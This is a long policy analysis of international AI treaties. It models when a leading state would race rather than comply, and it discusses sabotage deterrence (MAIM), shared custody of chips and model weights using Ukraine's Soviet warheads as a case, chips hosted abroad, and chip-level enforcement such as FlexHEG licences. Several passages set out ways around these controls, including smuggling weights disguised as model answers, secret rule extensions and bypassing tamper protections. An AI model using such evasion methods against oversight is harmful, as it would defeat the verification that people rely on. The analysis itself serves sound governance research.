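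The earlier worked example, in which the follower's chance of winning a war was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 and it attacked, shows why this works. Suppose the leader gives up enough of its coming strength that the follower's chance falls only to 0.2. The follower could then get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting in the second period, so the leader would have to offer it that much even without having promised to. Together with the whole first-period prize, this gives the follower 1.1 from peace, the same as it could get from war. If its chance stays slightly above 0.2, it prefers peace, and the leader still gets about 0.9, compared with 0.7 from fighting.

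Chadefaux's main historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, but the United States had announced that it would build one "second to none" and had the economy to do it. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their fleets, which meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. However, the treaty restricted the size of cruisers but not their number, and the signatories then built more of them. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

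The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority rather than trying to hold Germany's economy down. The Authority monitored production and could fine offenders. It had no force of its own, but Chadefaux argues that its monitoring would give early warning and that any sustained breach would plainly be deliberate. Germany could grow richer without France having to fear how it used the steel.

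Chadefaux also describes when such bargains fail. A state can't hand over experience or knowledge the way it can hand over ships. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided, so the rising state can only concede too little or too much. Sometimes the same things make a state both strong and rich, so reassuring its neighbours costs it income. His example is China, which might not accept slower growth to calm the countries around it.

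AI has all of these problems to some degree. A state that shares its algorithms still knows them itself. One more training run might produce a system that does AI research by itself, which would add a lot of power in one step. The chips that run a bank's software can also be used to design weapons, so any cap tight enough to reassure a follower will slow the leader's economic growth somewhat.

### What the likely leader gives up

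For these reasons the likely leader gives up more than any other state under a balance-of-power guarantee, and it may prefer to race. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of that choice. Rough parity under a treaty is worth 1, winning an unrestrained race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If r is the risk that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and w is a state's chance of winning it otherwise, leaving the treaty has a higher expected value than staying only when W × (1 − r) × w is greater than 1.

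They suggest that W might be 1.5 and r at least 10 percent, partly because of a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. With those values, a state would leave the treaty only if it were more than 74 percent sure of winning. The same formula gives how high the risk of catastrophe must be to keep a state in the treaty as its lead grows.

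| Leader's chance of winning a race | Risk that keeps it in if winning is worth 1.5 | Risk that keeps it in if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None needed | 17% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

A power shift moves the leader down this table while the treaty's text stays the same. An effective balance-of-power guarantee keeps both states near the top, where even modest worries about catastrophe are enough to make them prefer a treaty to racing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model overstates the appeal of treaties in one respect, since most governments would rather lose a race to a rival than see everyone destroyed, which makes racing more tempting. They add that a follower could offer a reluctant leader concessions to make parity more attractive.

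The parties would also have to agree on what counts as parity, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be difficult. One state may own more chips while the other gets more out of each chip. An equal cap would make the state with more chips give up far more, but a cap in proportion to current holdings would write its lead into the treaty. AI capabilities are harder to compare than the navies of 1922, whose ships could be counted and weighed. Barnett and Scher list how to measure America's lead in AI as an open research question.

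### Keeping the leader exposed to sabotage

Even without a treaty, followers can try to keep the leader in stage two. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose doing this through deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed close to dominance or to losing control of its AI. The state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally fire missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary, but they also think states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force.

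All of this depends on the leader being unable to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to expand it later to hold ten times as many chips. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers could still reach it afterwards.

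These are good arguments about present technology, but a leader's AI might well weaken them by finding the flaws in its own software or designing better missile defences. Barnett and Scher note that each side may run out of ways to sabotage the other as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

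The follower's choice in the previous section shows how the threat of attack weakens. If the follower's cyberattack, which has few drawbacks, stopped working and left only a missile strike with serious drawbacks and an even chance of success, the follower would tolerate a risk of 40 percent instead of 2 percent. The leader could then raise the risk well above 2 percent without provoking an attack. A follower that expected to lose its better options next year would also have a reason to use them this year.

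Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack. Barnett and Scher suggest banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Other states would probably see a breach of such a ban in time, because a bunker for a giant computer takes years to dig. States could not ban better software security in the same way, since it also keeps terrorists from stealing the models. Once the leader can defend its data centres against both hackers and missiles, its rivals can only threaten to hit something else, and few governments would risk nuclear war over a training run.

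A mutual veto is meant to leave each side exposed to the other in the same way, but without anyone having to break in. Aarne and Petrie describe it as a less explosive version of MAIM. Better defences wouldn't weaken the veto. The leader would have to replace the chips it covers, so it lasts for as long as that takes.

### Dividing the bargain into small steps

The parties could also divide their exchanges into small steps so that no single breach gains much. Suppose the leader shares its newest models every quarter and the follower supplies chip-making equipment in return. Each delivery costs the sender 1 and is worth 1.5 to the recipient, so each side gains 0.5 a quarter. If they exchanged ten quarters' worth at once, the leader could save 10 by not delivering and would have no future exchanges to lose. With quarterly deliveries, it saves only 1 by cheating and loses 0.5 for each future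 exchange it forfeits, so it will keep delivering as long as it expects more than two further exchanges.

If both sides know which exchange will be the last, the leader will cheat on that one, so the follower won't deliver. Neither side then has a reason to be honest in the exchange before, and so on back to the start. The arrangement therefore needs an uncertain end. In this example, it holds as long as each side believes, every quarter, that the chance of another exchange is better than two in three.

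*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models disputes in which each concession makes the receiving state stronger in the next round. Two states bargain over territory, and the territory each holds determines its chance of winning a war. If that chance changes smoothly with territory, war never occurs in the model, because the state making demands can always make one small enough for the other to accept.

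Peace of this kind can still leave the weaker side with nothing. Suppose two states each begin with half the territory, and every additional percent of it adds one percentage point to a state's chance of winning a war. Both value the next period at 90 percent of the present one, and a war would do as much damage as losing one period's use of the whole territory. By Fearon's formula, the state that sets the terms can then take 1 percent of the territory each period until it has everything after 50 periods, because no single loss is worth fighting over. If territory affects the odds less, the concessions stop at a roughly equal division. AI that helps to build better AI looks more like the first case, because a small gain makes the next one easier.

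Small steps can also fail when one step causes a large jump in power. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range, where land on the far side gives its new owner a sudden military advantage. Even a small demand for that land may lead the other state to fight. For AI, the equivalent might be the first system that can run a research programme without people. States could all agree to raise a cap on training runs a little each year, and find that one ordinary increase had given the leader such a system. In the quarterly exchange, a leader whose AI had learned to build its own equipment would stop delivering at once. Small steps would limit the follower's loss to one delivery instead of ten, but they would not protect it from what the leader did next.

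### A state that keeps every cap

Suppose two states sign a treaty with equal caps on the size of training runs, on total chips and on test scores, and both fully comply. The first uses 20 percent of its chips for AI research and the rest for commercial services. The second uses 80 percent for research, running thousands of AI systems that look for better algorithms. Suppose also that four times the research computing doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the second state's algorithms become twice as efficient every six months while the first state's take a year. After three years, the second state's algorithms are 64 times as efficient as at signing and the first state's are 8 times as efficient, so the second state gets eight times as much work out of each chip.

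Neither country has broken the treaty. Both still comply with the cap on run size, though a permitted run now accomplishes far more, and they still have the same number of chips. If the test-score cap works, neither country has a system above the limit, but the leader can run eight times as many copies of a system just below it. A rule on sharing models would help only if it also covered research methods, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

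These figures depend on how much research speeds up with extra computing. If progress needs large experimental training runs, the cap on run size would slow the leader too, and the gap would be smaller. Aarne and Petrie think AI already appears to accelerate work on algorithms, and warn that a state could put its spare computing into ever better AI research assistants. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about MAIM, arguing that once AI can automate AI research, a state might break out very quickly even with limited computing. The parties might then have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify.

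A mutual veto holds up better, because the follower could refuse to license the leader's chips even if the leader had stayed within every cap. But the follower would first have to notice the lead, and the leader's data centres would look no busier than before. Capping the research itself would be more direct. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the veto might apply only to chips used for AI research and development, while other chips would run finished systems and could not be used for research. To show compliance, the leader would have to let its rival check what its research chips were doing, which is probably the secret it would least like to share.

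## Shared custody of chips and model weights

Shared custody changes who holds an asset, such as a hall full of chips or a set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), so that no single party can use it without another's consent. A veto over the leader's research chips gives the follower little protection if the leader houses and guards the chips itself. If the follower refused a licence, the leader could have its engineers look for a way around the refusal.

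Several arrangements that resemble shared custody leave one party free to act alone. Under inspection, for example, other parties can see an asset but its owner keeps it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have each government gather its AI chips, including any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), into declared sites on its own territory. A register would list each chip's location and serial number. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have all its chips. Other governments would know where the chips were, but they would have to attack the sites to stop the chips running.

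Licensed access puts all the control on one side. A company that rents time on someone else's chips depends on the owner, who can cut it off. If the leader's chips needed licences from the follower to run, the dependence would be reversed. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this could give the follower arbitrary political control over the leader's hardware.

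Joint ownership on paper is the arrangement most easily mistaken for shared custody, because a treaty may require several states to decide together. But if one state holds all the codes, the others must trust it to keep that commitment. Four heads of state had an agreement of this kind over the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

### Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, and thousands of smaller tactical weapons. Under agreements signed that December, the heads of state of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were to confer over a special telephone line and decide together on any use of nuclear weapons. But only Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces, Marshal Shaposhnikov, had the authority to launch. Sinovets and Budjeryn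 (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, add that Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

Ukraine wanted a "blocking button" that would stop a missile launch from its territory. At a meeting in April 1992, the head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. President Leonid Kravchuk settled for a procedure in which he and the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine would exchange codes. This would have worked only if the general, on receiving a launch order from Moscow, had chosen to consult Kravchuk first.

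So Ukraine had weapons on its soil that it could neither fire nor reliably stop Moscow from firing. Belarus, which had 81 mobile missiles, was in the same position. The speaker of its parliament told members in February 1993 that "we do not control them" (Budjeryn 2022, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*). Belarus voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state without first asking for anything in return.

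Ukraine held out for more, and it had a stronger bargaining position because it might have become able to launch the weapons itself. It had its own missile designers and a factory that made parts of the Soviet command system. Estimates of how long it would have needed to gain launch control range from 6 to 18 months. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers at the time thought it would take 6 to 12 months. Bruce Blair, an expert on Soviet command systems quoted by Sinovets and Budjeryn, called the coded locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

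Even with launch control, Ukraine would not have had a lasting deterrent. Its newest missiles could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out targets in European Russia. The warheads needed Russian servicing and would have expired within five to ten years. Ukraine's space agency estimated that a guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion.

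Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons, and in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads had left by 1996, and Ukraine received fuel for its power stations as compensation for the warheads' uranium. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. The memorandum named no penalty for a breach, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea and refused to attend the consultations the memorandum provides for, according to the Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (2020). Ukraine registered the agreement with the UN only on 2 October 2014, after Russia had broken it, according to the registration date on the published text, the United Nations' *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994).

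Many Ukrainians now think their country should have kept the weapons, but several participants at the Belfer Center's conference on the memorandum disagreed, because trying to seize control of them would have cost Ukraine aid it badly needed and might have brought a Russian attack. A holder is in danger during the months it spends breaking the locks, since the other side has a reason to strike before it finishes. Ukraine could not have kept the warheads on those terms for long, but once they were gone it had nothing left to withhold. A follower whose security depends on holding one of the leader's assets has to keep holding it for as long as the promise is meant to last.

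### American weapons in allied countries

During the Cold War, the United States stationed nuclear warheads in Europe for allied aircraft and missiles, under what is often called a dual-key arrangement. The ally operated the aircraft or missile, and American troops guarded the warhead until Washington released it.

President Kennedy doubted that the guards were enough. He halted further shipments until there were plans to fit the weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. His order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, for both American and foreign forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon or a deranged soldier from firing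 one.

Once the locks were in place, an ally could not use the warheads by itself. It could also refuse to let its aircraft deliver an American bomb, so both sides had a veto over that one weapon. But Washington had thousands of other weapons it could use without asking anyone. Patell and Guest make the related point that the locks constrain individual soldiers but not the military as a whole.

Italy wanted control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Britain, the closest ally of the United States, obtained written understandings about how the two governments would reach a decision, and routinely asked for them to be reaffirmed when either country changed its leader. The National Security Archive found that American officials wanted to keep the understandings loose to preserve their freedom of action. Britain's requests were a sensible response to the type-shift problem, in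 which the person who made a promise may not be the person who has to keep it.

Russia could have used the warheads in Ukraine without another country's consent, and the United States could have done the same with most of its arsenal. Joint control restrains a strong party only to the extent that it has no other way to achieve the same end. A leading AI power that put a tenth of its chips under joint control and kept sole control of the rest would be in the same position as the United States, with its allies able to veto the use of only a small part of its power.

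### Splitting a key

Anyone who knows a lock's code can open it, but cryptographers can divide the code so that several parties must cooperate. Suppose the United States, China and Switzerland want any two of them, but none alone, to be able to unlock a store of model weights. If the code is 20, a machine that all three trust draws a straight line that starts at a height of 20 and rises by 3 with every step to the right. The machine gives the United States the line's height at step 1 (23), China the height at step 2 (26) and Switzerland the height at step 3 (29), then erases the code.

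Two points determine a line. If Washington and Beijing compare notes, they can see that the line rises by 3 per step, go back one step from 23, and get 20. China and Switzerland would get the same answer. Washington alone has one point, and lines through one point can start at any height, so it has learned nothing about the code. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, which makes this strictly true.)

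The parties also have to choose how many keys the lock needs. Suppose the leader holds one of three keys and has a 10 percent chance of bribing or frightening each of the other holders. Its chance of opening the lock is 19 percent if any two keys are enough, and 1 percent if all three are needed. But a lock that needs all three can't be opened if any party loses its key or refuses to cooperate. If each key is unavailable 5 percent of the time, the three-key lock can't be opened about 14 percent of the time, and the two-key lock less than 1 percent.

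Anyone who has assembled the full code can remember it, so the best designs never assemble it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which the chips for a training run start only when every party has approved that particular job with its own cryptographic signature. Each new job needs new approvals. But a split key works only while the lock holds, and the Ukrainian estimates suggest how long that might be when a capable state has physical possession of what is locked. Someone other than the leader therefore also has to control the building where the chips are kept.

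### Why weights are harder to hold than warheads

A warhead can be in only one place. Ukraine could count the warheads it sent to Russia, and in April 1992 it won the right to help verify their destruction. Model weights are harder to track because they are a computer file, which can be copied. A model made of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes.

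Shared custody of model weights fails once the leader has a complete copy and enough chips to run it, because the leader can then use the model without anyone's consent. The custodians could not detect the breach by inspecting their own file, since copying leaves it unchanged. Returning the copy would not repair the breach, because the leader could not prove that it had not made another.

Shared custody has to begin before the model is trained. If a company trained a model in its own data centre and then deposited the weights with a neutral custodian, the follower would have no way to know what the company had kept. The parties would have to train the model on jointly held machines, encrypt each saved version with a key that no one holds in full, and run the finished model in the same place. Users would send questions and receive answers without the weights leaving the site.

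Some of the model's ability could still leak out. If the custodians let through one megabyte of answers per second, an insider able to disguise the weights as answers could smuggle out a terabyte in about twelve days. A lower limit would slow the smuggling but also reduce the number of people who could use the model. The leader could also train a new model to imitate the answers, which would transfer some of the ability without copying the weights.

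The hardware is the larger problem. A chip has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them, and Harack and colleagues warn that a state with physical access to the hardware might extract secrets or alter how the system behaves. They see the main technical barriers to a jointly controlled data centre as security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The parties could cut the site off from outside networks if it only checked compliance, but not if it also had to answer customers' queries.

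Backups create another difficulty. Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every storage device in the building in case of an attack. The leader could not keep a spare copy at home, because having a complete copy there would end the arrangement. The follower could therefore destroy a year's training whenever it chose. An encrypted backup at a second jointly held site would protect against accidents, but the leader would have to trust that the follower could not wipe both sites.

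Custodians can guard a model's weights, but the researchers who trained it will still remember how they did it. Ukraine similarly kept its engineers when it gave up its warheads, and unconfirmed reports suggest that Soviet warhead designs had reached its main missile bureau in late 1991. If a model took four months to train on 100,000 chips, a leader with 100,000 spare chips elsewhere could train it again in about four months. Custody of weights therefore works only if the parties also control most of the chips.

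### Chips abroad as hostages

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They chose chips because it is hard to decide when to return a deposit. A leader that knows it will get its deposit back in five years can wait until then and break its word. Chips avoid this problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while the leader uses them for training and for serving customers.

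Harack and colleagues describe a version with more safeguards, a neutral data centre in a third country. Both sides verify the building and its equipment and have staff on site, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. A state that quits the treaty loses whatever it has placed there. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move chips in gradually and in lockstep, so each sees the other take the same risk. If a single host might threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, the parties could spread the chips over several countries.

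A government would be reluctant to run military AI in a foreign building. Harack and colleagues speculate that each state could keep finished military systems at home, in sealed data centres the size of a shipping container, and develop new models only at large sites that everyone knew about. A state that left the treaty would then risk its AI development but not its means of defence, so its rivals would gain less from attacking it first.

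The host might be unwilling to enforce the bargain, or too eager to. Chips that the host can use are collateral, in the sense of the earlier comparison with hostages, and they tempt the host to accuse the leader of a breach. Chips that the host can't use remove that temptation, but they also remove the reward for acting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that destroy their own abilities when someone tampers with them as moderately feasible within one to five years. If such chips also needed the leader's codes to run, they would be close to pure hostages. The host could still punish a breach by cutting off the electricity.

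### Does any host have this power now?

American companies were already planning large data centres abroad in 2025. That May, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The United Arab Emirates could physically stop such a site within minutes by cutting its power. Harack and colleagues point out that a host country can always take a site by force, even if the owner guards it like an embassy, and can control which people and equipment go in.

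A host country may be able to close a data centre but have little reason to do so to enforce a treaty. The UAE depends on the United States for advanced chips and hosts American forces, so seizing an American site would do it serious harm, while the United States would lose one site among many. Beijing would hardly rely on an American partner to punish Washington. Washington is least willing to send chips to the governments most willing to punish it, which may be the hardest obstacle to the idea. A neutral data centre staffed by both sides is one possible compromise, but nobody has yet tested one with a large share of any country's chips.

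### How long the leader would need to rebuild

The harm from losing the chips depends on how fast the leader can replace them. Suppose the leader has 1.5 million chips, of which 600,000 are abroad, and can make 50,000 a month. If it breaks the treaty and loses the chips abroad, it needs a year to replace them. If AI later lets it make 200,000 a month, it needs only three months. The host would still hold the same 600,000 chips, but the leader would lose only a quarter as much computing time.

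A treaty could require the leader to keep a fixed share of its chips abroad instead of a fixed number. If the leader's total grew to 6 million and 40 percent had to be abroad, the host would have 2.4 million, and replacing them would again take a year. Patell and Guest suggest increasing a deposit in this way as the leader's economy grows. But the leader would have to keep sending chips after it had pulled ahead, and the others would need inspections to count the chips it kept at home.

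The leader could also build replacements for its hosted chips before it broke its promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with rules built into chips, notes that a state able to make its own chips could leave such an agreement gradually, but that this would give the others a chance to react. It also raises the possibility of deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make chips alone. That would protect hosted chips too, because the leader could not replace the ones it lost without the others' help. The leader would have to agree to this while it still lacked a full supply chain of its own, and it would have to be unable to build one quickly afterwards, even with the help of its AI.

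### Could the leader take the chips back by force?

Patell and Guest think the host could partly remedy this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed the leader attacking. The leader would then have to surprise the follower and the host at the same moment, which is harder if the chips are spread across more sites. If the leader had a 95 percent chance of capturing any one site before anyone could destroy the chips there, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 77 percent chance of capturing all of five sites and a 36 percent chance of capturing all of twenty.

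These odds matter less than they appear to, because the leader would fight for the chips only if it still needed them. In that case, the threat to destroy them still gives the follower some leverage. The leader might find it easier to threaten the host. A small country warned privately the night before a breach might decide not to intervene. Staffing a neutral data centre with people from both sides helps, because the follower's own staff could destroy the chips even if the host backed down.

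The five tests give different answers as the leader needs the others less.

| Test of chips held abroad | Leader still needs supplies and markets | Leader needs only not to be attacked | Leader needs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them? | The host, securely | The host, unless the leader raids it | The leader could take or ignore them |
| Are they still valuable to the leader? | Very, while chips are scarce | Less each year, unless the number abroad grows | Hardly at all |
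| How long would replacing them take? | Perhaps years without foreign factories | Months, or no time if it has stockpiled | It has already replaced them |
| Who enforces, and can the leader stop them? | The host, with suppliers behind it | The host and the follower's staff, under threat | Anyone who tries risks destruction |
| Would others see a breach in time? | Probably, if they can inspect sites at home | Less surely, as more chips come from home factories | Probably too late to matter |

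Shared custody works best while the leader still depends on foreign suppliers, though at that stage suppliers can also punish it in other ways. Custody adds most in the next stage, when a trade embargo no longer hurts the leader but much of its computing is still in data centres that others control. It adds something only if the leader moved the chips before it could make enough of its own. If the United States and China each placed 40 percent of their chips in neutral data centres now, neither could quickly replace them.

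By the last stage the leader can manage without the chips, so losing them is no penalty. Shared custody can still delay that stage if the AI systems the leader needs to reach it run only on jointly held machines, because the leader would lose access to those systems as soon as it broke the treaty. But it would keep what they had already produced, such as missile defence designs from two years of work, even after the host cut the power.

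## Rules built into AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to AI chips that reports on or limits what they do. It doesn't require chips to cross a border, so no host country has to decide whether to cut their power. The leader may be more willing to accept a treaty that leaves its chips at home, but the follower has to trust a mechanism inside the leader's buildings, on chips that the leader's engineers handle every day.

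### Mechanisms that report and mechanisms that enforce

A reporting mechanism gives the other parties evidence of where a chip is or what it has done, without restricting its use. An enforcing mechanism stops the chip from breaking a rule. If the leader trains a model with ten times the permitted computing, a reporting mechanism exposes the breach, or at least leaves a gap in the records, and the follower has to decide how to respond. An enforcing mechanism would halt the training run at the cap.

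Location checks are the simplest reporting mechanism. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If the chip had been smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. Ansari's (2026) survey of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough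 and cost under $1 million over several years.

But a chip in the right place may still be computing something the treaty forbids. Other reporting mechanisms would count a chip's calculations or record its training runs. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain such counters, but Nvidia added them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking on an uncooperative owner.

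A renewable licence enforces a rule by requiring the chip to have a signed digital permission that expires after a set time. Without a new one, the chip slows down or stops. In one scheme, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Another design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each with its own licence check and its own piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

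Controls built into chips are common in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four include kill-switches, and three include licences renewed through firmware. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if nobody could verify that their owner was complying.

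*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a device, called a FlexHEG, with two parts. A "guarantee processor", whose design is open to public audit, checks the data moving in and out of an AI chip against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the processor from tampering. Because the parties can update the processor's software, they could use the same device to report on training runs one year and cap them the next.

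Reporting needs less protection than enforcement, because the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering, which inspectors would find when they sample the chips. For enforcement, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before anyone can bypass the rules, because an owner who breaks the treaty openly, such as a leader in stage three, doesn't mind leaving traces. Ansari doubts that even a state with specialised laboratories could defeat the protections on large numbers of chips one by one, and worries more about a flaw that someone introduces during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip at once.

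### How the parties would change the rules

If chips enforce a treaty, somebody has to be able to correct mistakes and adapt the rules to new technology. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, sets out a basic design for this. A small number of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, each hold a secret key for signing documents. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, which the factory writes into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

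1. The approvers agree on a set of rules, and all of them sign it. The device installs an update only if every signature matches.
2. Each update has an expiry date, for example three months away, and the device keeps its own clock.
3. If the approvers can't agree on the next update in time, a majority of them can extend the current one.
4. If they don't extend it either, the device locks down or, in a more advanced version, goes back to a simpler fallback ruleset.

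If the rules on a chip never expired, its owner could avoid stricter ones by never installing them. Aarne and Petrie expect the first updates to last perhaps a month, so that the parties can fix bugs quickly, and later ones to last longer. The parties might need to shorten the periods again if AI began to change so fast that the rules went out of date within weeks.

The fallback ruleset would always allow some computing. A small cluster of chips with slow connections could run anything, and larger ones could run models the authorities had once approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

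The design appeals to a follower mainly because no state can leave by changing its mind. If the leader elected a government that wanted to scrap the treaty, its chips would keep applying the old rules. The type-shift problem therefore matters less while the leader depends on those chips.

### Who could hold whom hostage

Any party that can refuse to sign can also demand something in return for signing. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of smaller states that signs as one.

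| Voting rule | Who can block a new rule? | Who can lock the chips by not signing? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign updates, and nobody can extend them | Any one | Any one | One approver demands concessions as the expiry date approaches |
| All three sign updates, and any one can extend them | Any one | Only all three together | One approver secretly keeps old, looser rules alive |
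| All three sign updates, and any two can extend them | Any one | Any two | Two approvers squeeze the third |
| Any two sign updates and extensions | Any two | Any two | Two approvers write rules that harm only the third |

If any one approver can extend the rules, no single approver can shut the system down, but cheating becomes easier. A state could sign a stricter ruleset with the other parties, then sign an extension of the old one for a secret data centre, where the chips could not detect that the rules had changed. The other parties could require every chip to prove which version it was running, though a government might claim that any chips that failed to respond had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers its signatures, so that nobody could issue two conflicting documents.

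They settle on extension by a majority as a simple and probably workable compromise. They admit that two of the three approvers could still act together against the third, and that some people might welcome this as a way to force a fairer division of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. Letting two approvers write new rules goes much further, because they could, for instance, slow down a type of chip that only the third used. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. But if every approver has a veto, the one least worried about a danger decides whether the others may guard against it.

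A treaty between the United States and China alone couldn't use the majority rule, because a majority of two is two, so either side could lock all the chips by refusing an extension. The two governments would need a third approver that both trusted, or they would have to let each side extend the rules alone and watch for secret extensions.

While all the parties depend on the same kind of chips, a lockdown hurts them about equally, so a threat to cause one is less believable. Suppose the leader later moves 80 percent of its AI work to new chips without the mechanism, while the follower still does 90 percent of its work on chips that have it. If the leader then refuses to sign, it loses 20 percent of its computing and the follower loses 90 percent. The leader can now use the veto that was meant to protect the follower to threaten it. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar case, in which an approver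 gets around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to renew everyone else's.

A follower can protect itself by insisting on the right to extend the rules with its signature alone, so that it could keep its chips running whatever the leader did. But the leader would have the same right, and could keep an outdated cap in force for its own chips indefinitely. The fallback ruleset would protect the follower less, since its banks and hospitals could carry on but its AI research would stop.

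### When breaking the rules pays

The race model from the discussion of balance-of-power guarantees, in which parity is worth 1, also gives the condition for staying in such a treaty. In Aarne and Petrie's notation, the treaty is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the risk of catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the treaty goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. With their values of 1.5 and 0.1, breaking it pays only above the 74 percent chance of winning found earlier. If the others noticed at once and the two sides were equally matched, the chance would be about 50 percent, and the breach would be worth only 0.68.

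Since the chance of winning cannot exceed 100 percent, a high enough risk of catastrophe makes the treaty stable however large the state's lead. The inequality requires P(doom) to exceed 1 − 1/U(W). The appendix gives this threshold as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake. The two versions agree when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the printed one is 67 percent, and if it is worth 4, they are 75 and 25 percent. In the last case, with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, a state certain of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from breaking a treaty that is stable by the printed threshold.

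If a power shift gives the leader a 95 percent chance of winning, breaking the treaty is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.28 to it, compared with 1 for parity, so the leader breaks the treaty. It would stay only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 30 percent or more, or if the follower offered concessions that made the treaty worth 28 percent more to it than parity.

The follower may break the treaty first, even though it would rather keep it. If the leader moves first, the follower has a 5 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 0.07. If moving first would give the follower, say, a 30 percent chance, its expected payoff is about 0.41. That is far less than the 1 it gets from the treaty, but about six times what it gets by waiting for the leader to leave. Once the follower becomes convinced that the leader will leave, its best choice is to leave first.

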